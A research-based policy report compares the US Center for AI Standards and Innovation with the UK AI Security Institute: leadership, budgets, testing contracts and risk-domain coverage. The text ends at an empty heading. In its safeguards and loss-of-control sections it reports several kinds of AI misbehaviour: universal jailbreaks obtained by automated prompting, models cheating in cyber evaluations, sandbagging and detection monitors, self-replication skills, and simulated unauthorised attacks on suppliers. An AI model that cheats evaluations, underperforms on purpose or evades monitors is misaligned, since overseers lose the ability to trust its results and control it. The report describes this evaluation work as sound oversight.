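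All of them agree that the government picked a technical expert and withdrew the offer or the job within days. The companies that build advanced models are the obvious place to find people who can test them, and the British institute's leaders include former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If Transformer is right about the motive for the withdrawal, an American candidate from one of these companies would have to consider whether the administration's quarrel with a former employer could end the appointment.

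The Commerce Department appointed Chris Fall, a senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, as director of CAISI. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had then been a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He resigned three months after his appointment, and the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports a department official as saying that everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was temporary. Officials had not said so publicly. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* notes that this was the centre's second change of leadership in three months.

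Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of CAISI. He had been sworn in at NIST only about three weeks earlier, on 30 June, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). CAISI is supposed to report to the NIST director, so on paper Raman now reports to himself. In July, Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but they had not done so by 8 November, almost 16 weeks after Fall's resignation.

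Raman's divided attention, the dismissal of Burns and the hiring freeze explain CAISI's difficulties better than its acting leadership does, because the British institute has also had a temporary head for a long time and has kept growing. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became its full-time interim director in September 2025 and still had that title in spring 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* posting also advertised for a second leader to work alongside the director, with responsibility for scientific direction and attracting researchers.

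### The reporting line to the White House

On 12 October Reuters reported, citing the news site The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The report did not name them. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI has 30 to 40 people, so the move would take almost a tenth of its staff and probably a much larger share of its leadership.

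White House involvement began earlier. According to a senior Commerce official, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months before. That puts the invitation in about April, when the department chose Burns and then replaced him with Fall. A White House official said the move was planned because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and a need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

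The Associated Press later described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials told it anonymously that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. The change is probably real, because the two reports rely on different anonymous sources and agree on its direction. It is less certain whether anyone has formally changed jobs, and NIST's website still listed the centre under the NIST director at the end of September.

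Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons and alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped the government would appoint "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The worry has some basis, since the administration had already stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June.

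Supporters of the change reply that being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The case for prominence is fairly good. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier in 2026, CAISI appears to have tested at least one of them, but Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence on the outcome. The president's advisers and cabinet members made the decision among themselves. Testers who work beside those advisers would have a better chance of influencing such decisions.

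The argument about money is weaker, at least for now. The White House had already asked Congress to more than double CAISI's funding, and the House committee offered only about half of the amount requested. Closer ties to the White House wouldn't change the committee's mind. They could help with decisions the president controls, such as lending staff from other agencies or setting the size of the fiscal 2028 request, which IFP calls the administration's most powerful tool for influencing later budgets. But the agencies that pay lent staff can recall them, so these loans would do little for the centre's independence.

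UK AISI also belongs to a government ministry, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, yet it published its findings on Mythos within days. Closeness to political leaders therefore doesn't necessarily stop a testing institute from publishing. The American case is more worrying because the White House had blocked publication and, according to Transformer, removed a director before it took a larger part in running the centre.

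Congress may move the centre again. Obernolte's bill also calls for a study of whether to move it from NIST to another Commerce Department office or make it a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of Commerce altogether, to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. They worry that Commerce's purpose of promoting economic growth could conflict with a testing centre's duty to report that a profitable product is dangerous.

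## What does it cost to test one risk domain?

UK AISI has paid outside suppliers about £1.8 million for tests in chemistry and biology, and about £1.6 million for two sets of cyber ranges. These figures don't include the pay of its own researchers. Under the assumptions of IFP's cost model, a centre with CAISI's $10 million a year could employ about 22 people, which would leave two or three testers for each of five risk domains.

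### What the UK institute has bought

DSIT publishes notices of the contracts it awards for the institute. The table lists ten that paid for testing, worth about £16 million in total, but there are probably others.

| Date | Supplier | Price | What the contract paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | FutureHouse | £235,084 | Biology tests for models that use tools |
| July 2024 | Deloitte | £400,000 | Automated chemistry and biology benchmarks |
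| August 2024 | Imperial College Projects | £210,281 | One laboratory uplift trial |
| September 2024 | Pattern Labs | Almost £460,000 | Attacks on models' safeguards, and defences |
| October 2024 | Smarter Society | £2,300,000 | A fund for evaluations by outside groups |
| December 2024 | Hack The Box | £590,500 | Cyber ranges resembling critical infrastructure |
| January 2025 | SpecterOps | £999,600 | Cyber ranges resembling company networks |
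| February 2025 | Deloitte | £950,000 | Chemistry and biology questions, expert scores and grading |
| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | £5,000,000 | Research partner for cyber and autonomy |
| August 2025 | Prolific | £5,000,000 | Participants for 40 to 60 human studies |

The institute began buying biology tests within weeks of its launch. DSIT chose FutureHouse, a San Francisco research laboratory, without a competition and gave it eight weeks to deliver them (DSIT, 2024). Deloitte's £400,000 contract followed in July. The award notice, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), mentions only biology in its title, but its description also covers chemistry.

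In August 2024 DSIT invited bids for a £950,000 contract (DSIT, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, 2024), and six months later it awarded that contract to Deloitte (DSIT, *AISI ChemBio*, 2025). The two notices share a procurement identifier, and the award notice cites the tender's notice number as its earlier publication. Counting them as two contracts would overstate the institute's spending by £950,000. The £400,000 contract is separate. It has its own identifier, and DSIT awarded it six weeks before the tender opened.

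For the £950,000, Deloitte had to write questions and marking schemes, and supply experts to take the tests and grade models' answers. It also had to support the institute's uplift studies. DSIT expected about 9% of the money, or £85,500, to go to a subcontractor for laboratory work.

Under the cyber contracts, DSIT bought whole simulated networks. Its notices for both the company ranges and the infrastructure ranges asked for the network design, the tasks, an automated grader and scores for human experts. Suppliers also had to provide a working solution to every task, to show that a model hadn't failed because the test was broken. DSIT barred them from trying the tasks on any model whose use is logged, presumably to keep developers from training on the answers.

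Hack The Box's price may be higher than the table shows. DSIT (2024) estimated first-year charges at £754,166 in the order form to set legal liability, and VAT would explain only part of the difference. The SpecterOps contract probably paid for "The Last Ones", the institute's 32-step attack on a corporate network. In SpecterOps' sales datasheet, *Cyber Ranges for AI* (2026), the institute thanks the company for ranges "foundational" to its research on multi-step attacks.

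Safeguard testing was cheaper. The security company Pattern Labs supplied a research team for six months at about £77,000 a month. According to the trade news site PublicTechnology, the team met an institute researcher weekly and delivered new attacks, defences against them, and sets of requests that a model should refuse. The often quoted total of £500,000 is rounded.

The two £5 million contracts are harder to turn into a price per test. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives neither a duration nor a list of deliverables for the contract with Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, so it would be wrong to treat the £5 million as the annual cost of a domain. The contract's value is also double DSIT's first estimate. DSIT (2025) paid Smarter Society £2.3 million, officially to administer a fund, but the sum is so large that it almost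 certainly included money for the people who built the evaluations.

Some costs are not tied to a single risk domain. DSIT agreed to pay £150,000 for security specialists to try to break into up to 20 of UK AISI's software applications a year. If that covers a single year, it is about 0.2% of UK AISI's budget, but would be 2% of CAISI's. DSIT also paid the French organisation SaferAI £63,543 to review UK AISI's methods of assessing risk (DSIT, 2025).

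### Why some domains cost more than others

Setting up a domain seems to cost about the same for cyberattacks as for chemical and biological weapons. The four chemistry and biology contracts total £1.8 million, and the two sets of cyber ranges £1.6 million. The European Commission budgeted similar amounts when it sought contractors to test models under the EU's AI Act. The EU AI Act Newsletter put the whole tender at €9.08 million in six lots. According to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Commission allotted €1.8 million to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and €2 million to cyberattack (£1.6 million and £1.7 million at €1.15 to the pound). Loss of control also got €1.8 million, and harmful manipulation €1.2 million.

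The larger difference is that testers can reset a cyber range, which is software, and run it again on the next model. Another institute can also use it without paying to build its own. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly ran Kimi K3, a Chinese model, through a range called "The Last Ones" (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

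An automated set of biology questions is just as easy to reuse. The recurring costs of weapons testing come from the parts that need people, such as specialists to get a laboratory plan from the model and mark it, and novices to attempt the work. Results from an uplift study of last year's model are a poor guide to this year's, so the institute has to recruit a new group and repeat the study.

Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, provides the clearest price for such studies. DSIT (2025) expects its £5 million to cover about 20 uplift studies, averaging 200 people for about four hours each, and 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with about 1,000 participants. That averages £83,000 to £125,000 a study for recruitment, payments and the online platform. The institute still has to design each study and grade the results.

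Larger groups make the result more precise, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, and so roughly four times the money. With 100 people in each group and about half succeeding, the 95% margin of error on the difference in success rates is about 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for groups of 55.

Laboratory work costs even more. In the £210,281 trial in DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), people with varying knowledge of biology were asked to carry out a laboratory task with either internet search, an advanced AI model or a human expert. DSIT called it a "short research study". Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a longer and much larger trial, with 153 participants and five tasks over eight weeks. If each participant worked 20 hours a week for £15 an hour, their pay alone would have come to about £370,000.

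Even that many participants were not enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the researchers had calculated they needed about 75 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. But the work proved harder for novices than experts and pilot tests had suggested, so the trial had less statistical power than planned. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another study that was too small to give statistically significant results. Its researchers still learned something from watching people use the AI, but an institute that wants to measure an effect can't save money by running a trial that is too small to detect it.

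Governments don't always have to pay for these studies. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the non-profit Sentinel Bio are funding a large laboratory study of novices, which may be the Active Site trial.

Cyber testing needs its own specialists, who are scarce. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute moved on from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a server to find a hidden string of text. These typically need only a few Linux containers, all visible to each other. A realistic cyber range needs several operating systems, firewalls between machines, misleading clues and software that watches for intruders. The institute runs its ranges as virtual machines on dedicated servers. Ghanem, who works on the institute's cyber tests, said few good ranges exist partly because the people who could build them are busy defending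 real networks.

The hardest cyber tests may also stop being cheap. EquiStamp, a testing company, has received a request for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said it would have to buy information about such flaws. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also buy them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, at least about as much as the SpecterOps ranges. The flaws would also lose their value as a test once the software's makers fixed them and the details became public.

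### The cost of running the models

Testers pay for the computing a model uses, and developers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long. A quiz uses few tokens, but a test in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools, can use millions.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects published prices for AI evaluations. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. Repeat runs matter because agents are unreliable. On one benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row.

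Researchers have cut the computing needed for one large set of quizzes by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. But the largest reduction so far for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

Costs also vary widely between models. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a long AI-research task cost between $3.90 and $89.90 on average, depending on the model. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was the most expensive and had the highest score, 0.790, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. A government institute has to test the most capable models whatever they cost, even when a company could reasonably choose a cheaper one.

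UK AISI's research suggests that cheap tests understate what agents can do. Its paper *More compute, more capability* raised the limit on how many tokens an agent could use. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite only when the limit reached 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed 50 million. The number of tokens needed grows with the length of the task, from millions for work that takes a person an hour to billions for work that takes a week.

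The token limit has a large effect on the cost. The suite has at least 78 tasks, and Hugging Face lists the price of Claude Opus 4.1 as $15 per million input tokens. At that price, attempting 78 tasks ten times each would cost at most about $29,000 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and $585,000 with a limit of 50 million. The real bill would usually be lower, because an agent stops when it solves a task and developers give discounts on text that a model reads repeatedly. However, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, which raises the bill.

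UK AISI can use public supercomputers, but they would reduce this cost only for open-weight models. Closed models run on their developers' machines, and the developers set the price, although they may waive it for a government tester.

### IFP's cost model

IFP's May 2026 estimate of CAISI's needs starts with a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and institutional costs, which gives about $350,000 per employee. The multiplier comes from NIST's accounts, in which internal running costs are 1.78 times salaries. IFP adds 10% for other overhead, then adds 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing.

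Each dollar of staff cost therefore requires $1.298 of budget (1.10 × 1.18). The number of people a budget supports is the budget divided by 1.298 and then by $350,000. A $10 million budget covers $7.7 million in staff costs, or 22 people.

Not all of the staff would test models. IFP splits the centre's main work into four parts, which would cost $52.0 million in its larger scenario. Building evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million, monitoring AI and running evaluations $13.7 million, working with industry and foreign standards bodies $10.2 million, and bringing outside expertise into government $3.5 million. If these figures are staff costs, as they appear to be, the first two parts would employ about 109 people, or 59% of a staff of 185. The table applies the same 59% to smaller budgets and divides everything equally among five domains, the number on UK AISI's list.

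| | $10m | $28m | $84m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 22 | 62 | 185 |
| Staff per domain | 4 | 12 | 37 |
| Testers per domain | 2–3 | 7 | 22 |
| Outside contracts per domain | $170,000 | $475,000 | $1.4m |
| Computing per domain | $136,000 | $380,000 | $1.1m |
| Likely test depth | 1–2 | 3, with 4 in one or two domains | 4 in most domains |

The depth ratings are judgements based on comparing these amounts with the British contract prices. With a $10 million budget, the $170,000 for contracts in each domain would not cover any of the chemistry and biology contracts, so most domains would be tested with public benchmarks and perhaps a few private questions. The centre would do better to specialise. If it put all 13 testers and the contract money into two domains, each would have six or seven people and more than $420,000 for contracts. That would be enough for some expert elicitation,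 but the other three domains would get almost nothing.

On a budget of $28 million, NIST's figure for the administration's fiscal 2027 request, the centre could pay for expert elicitation in each domain, with human scores for comparison. It could also afford a laboratory trial at Imperial's price of about $273,000. But a set of company cyber ranges, at $1.3 million, would use more than half of its contract money for the year. On $84 million, it could buy a $1.3 million contract for each domain every year.

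CAISI has $15 million for fiscal 2026 if half of its loan is counted. On this model, that would support 33 people, which is close to its probable staff size.

### What $26 million and $84 million would cover

IFP's $26 million version, which it calls a "limited" CAISI, would have about 57 staff by the same arithmetic. It would run core evaluations on new American and foreign models, covering weapons, cyberattack, Chinese propaganda and hidden backdoors. It would also do basic research on how other countries use AI, keep a small team in international standards bodies and meet with industry twice a year.

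The limited centre would have no capacity to do joint research with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or to add AI incidents to industry's emergency standards. It could do little to guide what intelligence agencies collect, or to help set up a planned centre where banks, utilities and others would share warnings about AI-enabled attacks.

The $84 million version, which IFP calls "equipped", would do all of this, test models more often and on many more tests, and work closely with intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects. Neither version would assign many staff to measuring general ability, which IFP thinks companies already do well. IFP doesn't mention human uplift studies for either version, and it doesn't list loss of human control among the critical risks that the limited centre would test for. The $84 million is therefore not an estimate of what it would cost to match UK AISI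 in every domain.

IFP's published figures also add up to slightly less than $84 million. The four parts imply about 149 staff. Adding one support employee for every six to ten of them, plus the overhead, contracts and computing, gives a total of $74 million to $79 million. Leadership and briefing teams may account for the rest.

### How well the assumptions hold up

IFP uses one salary for all staff, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. The error is probably small. If a third of the staff earned $250,000, about the top of federal pay, the $10 million centre would have 20 people instead of 22. The 1.8 multiplier may be too high, which would have the opposite effect, since NIST's running costs presumably include laboratories and equipment that an AI testing centre doesn't need.

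The computing share is more doubtful. Eight per cent of the base gives the $10 million centre about $680,000 a year to test all models in all domains. One thorough run of the British cyber suite on one expensive model could use most of that. The $84 million centre would have $5.7 million, enough for frequent testing but not for running every suite at the highest limits.

UK AISI also seems to spend a much smaller share of its budget on staff than the 77% in IFP's model. The middle of its advertised salary range is £105,000, or £189,000 after IFP's multiplier. At that rate, its 115 to 140 staff would cost £22 million to £26 million, or 33 to 40% of its £66 million budget. This estimate is rough, and some of the remaining money goes to research grants that have little to do with testing models. But if an American centre also spent 40% on staff, $84 million would employ 96 people instead of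 185, leaving far more for contracts, trials and computing.

IFP expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help build the tests for weapons risks, which reduces the number of specialists CAISI must employ. This is sensible, because those departments already have the experts and the classified data, but IFP's total leaves out what they would spend. If CAISI had to buy what UK AISI bought for chemistry and biology, it would pay about $2.3 million, almost three times the contract money in a $10 million budget. Even now, help from other departments doesn't seem to meet all of CAISI's needs, since Signature Science, a Texas contractor, has announced an agreement under which CAISI can order chemical and biological work from it.

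IFP's weakest assumption is that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". It relies on this to move engineers from building tests to running them after the first wave. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that tests meant to stay difficult for years are "saturated in months", as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). The co-founder of Armadin, which attacks clients' systems with AI to find weaknesses, told Axios that its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

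Private tests last longer, but not for many years. The SpecterOps contract ended in April 2025, and by May 2026 a model had completed both ranges the institute was using. AISI said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it was building new ranges and adding active defences. The old ranges still work for weaker models, as the Kimi K3 test showed, so the money wasn't wasted, but they can no longer show how far ahead the strongest models are.

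A $1.3 million set of ranges costs $260,000 a year if it lasts five years, but $1.3 million if it lasts only one. In IFP's model, a $10 million centre has about $850,000 a year for all its outside contracts, so it could not afford to replace even that one set every year.

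## What has the UK institute's budget let it test?

UK AISI has published tests in six risk domains, and four of them reach the top of the test-depth scale. It was already testing in most of these domains in May 2024, when it had just over 30 researchers. Its growth to more than 100 technical staff mainly made the tests harder and more realistic. It has published nothing on nuclear or radiological weapons, but this doesn't seem to be due to a lack of money.

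| Risk domain | Most demanding published work | Test depth |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Attacks on a simulated company network with no planted way in | 4 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | A trial of non-experts writing laboratory protocols, with some protocols checked in a laboratory | 4 |
| Safeguards | Attacks on the protections of companies' own models | 4 |
| Loss of control | Simulations of unauthorised behaviour, and tests of self-replication skills | 3 |
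| Persuasion | An experiment with more than 76,000 people | 4 |
| Effects on society | A test of how far models help with fraud and cybercrime | 2 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | 0 |

### Growth from 2023 to 2026

When Ian Hogarth joined the government in June 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher. By early 2024 the institute had two dozen, and 22 outside organisations were helping it run evaluations, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. The institute counted more than 30 technical researchers that May.

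The institute published its first test results the same month. They covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. By November 2024 the institute had added a fifth set of tests, on AI's effects on society.

Most later additions were more specialised. The institute's dated list of posts shows a self-replication benchmark in April 2025 and work on criminal misuse by that summer. In 2026 the institute added tests of whether agents can escape their closed environments and whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, wrote that the institute had tested more than 30 models and had deepened its cyber, chemical-biological and alignment tests during the year.

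The first 30 researchers were enough to cover most domains, and the next 70 mostly added depth. Staffing only partly explains this, because the models were improving too. In 2024 an easy test was still enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, so an institute that started with 30 people today would have a much harder job.

### Cyberattack

For its first published hacking results, AISI (2024) tested models on public capture-the-flag challenges as well as its own. The best models solved more than half of the challenges in a set written for high-school students.

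The institute now sorts its tasks into four difficulty levels, and the highest requires at least ten years of professional experience. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and on about 50% two years later. The first model to complete any expert-level task appeared in 2025.

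In an experiment described in the same report, engineers spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model, and its score rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version needed only about 13% as many tokens as the original to score 25%. Skilled staff can therefore save a lot of computing, so an institute that is short of engineers either spends more on computing to get the same result or underestimates the model.

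The institute has tested models on cyber ranges, which require them to combine many skills. These include "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network, and "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. On "The Last Ones", with a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 450*.

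Two months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version completed them in 6 of 10 and also solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together, because if the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time.

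The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

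Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least about 78%, with 95% confidence. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary ChatGPT users, but it does show what the models can do for OpenAI or anyone who gets past the safeguards. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

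The institute's hardest range can still distinguish new models from old ones, but it can't show which of the two newest is better. Published results on it cover only OpenAI's models, though the institute expects to test other companies' models.

The institute also uses its cyber tests to compare open-weight models with closed ones. In July 2026 it found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before a new ability becomes available without restrictions.

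The Trends Report had estimated a similar gap of four to eight months for general ability, but from other organisations' data. The cyber comparison is more useful to a government because it measures a dangerous skill directly and uses the institute's own tests.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, which casts some doubt on all the cyber scores. Someone therefore has to check the transcripts, and longer tests produce more of them. A rating of 4 is still clearly right, because the cyber ranges are realistic and the institute has replaced them as models caught up.

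### Chemical and biological weapons

The AI Security Institute has two private question sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By late 2025 the institute put the best model's score 60% above the experts' 38%, which works out at about 61%.

A separate set of questions covers troubleshooting, or finding out why an experiment failed. Biology experts scored 44%, and the best models scored about 83%. Every frontier model the institute tests now beats the experts. AI models also grade the answers, so any blind spot they share with the models under test would inflate the scores. The institute has published a method for checking such graders.

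Beginners in a laboratory often need help with what they see, so the institute wrote questions that combine photographs with the kind of message a novice might send. The questions cover problems such as picking out colonies in a dish, contamination and misread instruments. Models first beat experts on these questions in mid-2025. The models did less well at designing plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases but often failed to join them in the correct order.

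The tests of written laboratory protocols come closer to real use. An automated judge marks each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. The institute then had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check the marks. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024.

In the trial of non-experts writing virus protocols, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with AI than with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not the same as probabilities, so "almost five times as likely" overstates the result unless success was rare. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times higher would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is less than three times as many. The institute's Trends Report doesn't include the underlying percentages.

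This trial and the laboratory checks justify a rating of 4, but the published evidence on actual laboratory work is thin. The institute reports, without giving numbers, that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help and that those who consulted it more did better. The second finding could also reflect motivation, since keener participants may ask more questions and work more carefully.

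The institute probably publishes few numbers on chemistry and biology because of secrecy, since it has spent at least as much on outside contracts in those fields as on its cyber ranges. Between January and October 2026 it published at least nine posts about models' hacking abilities and only two about biology, both on 26 October. Neither was about chatbots helping people to make weapons. One reported that removing dangerous data from training protects specialised protein models, though the protection may not survive further training. The other described tests of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. If they can, any attempt to restrict access to the originals would be weaker.

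### Safeguards

The institute's red team looks especially for universal jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards that work on a wide range of harmful requests. It has found one for every system it has tested, and the answers it gets this way are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The most informative measure of a model's safeguards is how long an expert needs to bypass them. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological weapons for both. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known trick to bypass the first model's safeguards. The second model's took a new attack and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

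That improvement is uneven. Simple, widely known jailbreaks still work on some recent models, and even the well-defended ones are much easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models do not necessarily resist attack better. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

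The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts get around one chatbot's safeguards in London. After the chatbot refused direct requests for help with a biological weapon, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The institute passes its findings to the developers, who try to fix the problems. In February 2026 the institute published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

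The rating is 4 because the testers attack the same kinds of defences that companies use on their public models. The tests are a limited measure of danger, though, because getting an answer out of a model doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it. The attackers are also specialists, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to get past the defences.

A modest budget probably buys the most in safeguard testing, which mostly takes a few skilled people and some model time. But those people are scarce and have other work. The red team also studies whether models misbehave, and in July 2026 it reported on attacks against the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models.

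### Loss of control

This domain covers what models might do against their operators' wishes. The institute tests whether a model has the skills to escape human control and whether it shows signs that it might try to.

For the first question, the institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks and renting computers from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. The tasks are all simplified, and a real attempt would require a model to do them in sequence without anyone noticing.

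The institute also looks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Models can do it when told to. To find out whether they do it unprompted, the institute used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests, and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The lack of sandbagging in the transcripts is only moderately reassuring, because the monitor can only check what a model writes down, and a capable model might not write down its plan. As an alternative, the institute trains a classifier on the model's internal activity, but that also became less accurate on a larger model doing a harder task.

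Since 2025 more of the work has gone into the second question. The red team examined several Claude models for misaligned behaviour in 2025. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the institute studies both kinds of question. He also pointed to the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems working toward their operators' goals. Other partners contribute to that sum, and it funds outside researchers to look for solutions, so it does not measure the institute's spending on tests.

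The September simulations could justify a rating of 4 on their own, but they cover only one kind of misconduct. The self-replication tests are automated and simplified, with no human scores for comparison, which puts them at level 2. A rating of 3 is fairer for the domain as a whole. Testing in this domain is limited more by method than by budget, since nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would turn against its operators outside a test.

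### Persuasion

In December 2025 the institute published a study in *Science* of how well AI models change people's political views. More than 76,000 people discussed political issues with a model. The researchers measured participants' attitudes before and after, and compared them with those of a control group.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than making it bigger, and small open-weight models with this training could rival much larger ones. That matters for policy because a persuasion campaign would not need the most advanced model, and no company could stop it by withdrawing the service.

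The most effective way to persuade people was to fill the conversation with checkable factual claims. This also made the models less accurate, and the most persuasive models lost the most accuracy.

A second project tested whether chatbots' persuasive power has yet misled voters. In a survey of nearly 2,500 people, 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. The institute then ran randomised trials comparing chatbots with ordinary internet searches. Chatbots raised belief in true information and lowered belief in false information by almost the same amount as searches did. The two projects' results are compatible because the first studied models used to persuade people and the second studied people looking for information. The institute acknowledges that other researchers have found larger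 effects on misinformation.

The rating is 4, and the cost was probably modest. If each of the 76,000 people spent 20 minutes online at £9 an hour, they would have earned about £230,000 in total. On similarly rough assumptions, the 153 participants in Active Site's laboratory trial cost more. Persuasion is therefore one of the cheapest domains for trials with people, although designing and analysing a study this large takes specialists. The institute's Human Influence team has since studied how the wording of a question leads models to flatter their users, and tested in five languages whether AI systems admit to being AI.

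### Effects on society

To study emotional dependence on AI, the institute mostly measures how people use it. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, it found that 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. When Character.AI, a popular companion service, went down, posts on its Reddit forum rose in one case to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many users described anxiety or lost sleep. People who post there during an outage are probably more attached than most users, so this is evidence that dependence exists but not of how common it is.

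The institute has also tracked the tools that let AI agents act on their own. It classified more than 1,000 finance tools by how much freedom they give an agent, and found that new ones increasingly let agents make transfers and trades themselves. In 2026 it extended this monitoring to 177,000 tools of all kinds. That year it also ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on whether AI makes workers more productive.

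All of this is useful to ministers, but little of it tests what a particular model can do. The clearest exception is a method, published in early 2026, for measuring how much models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The rating is 2, and might be higher if the institute published the full results of its randomised trials on emotional reliance.

### The pause in cyber testing

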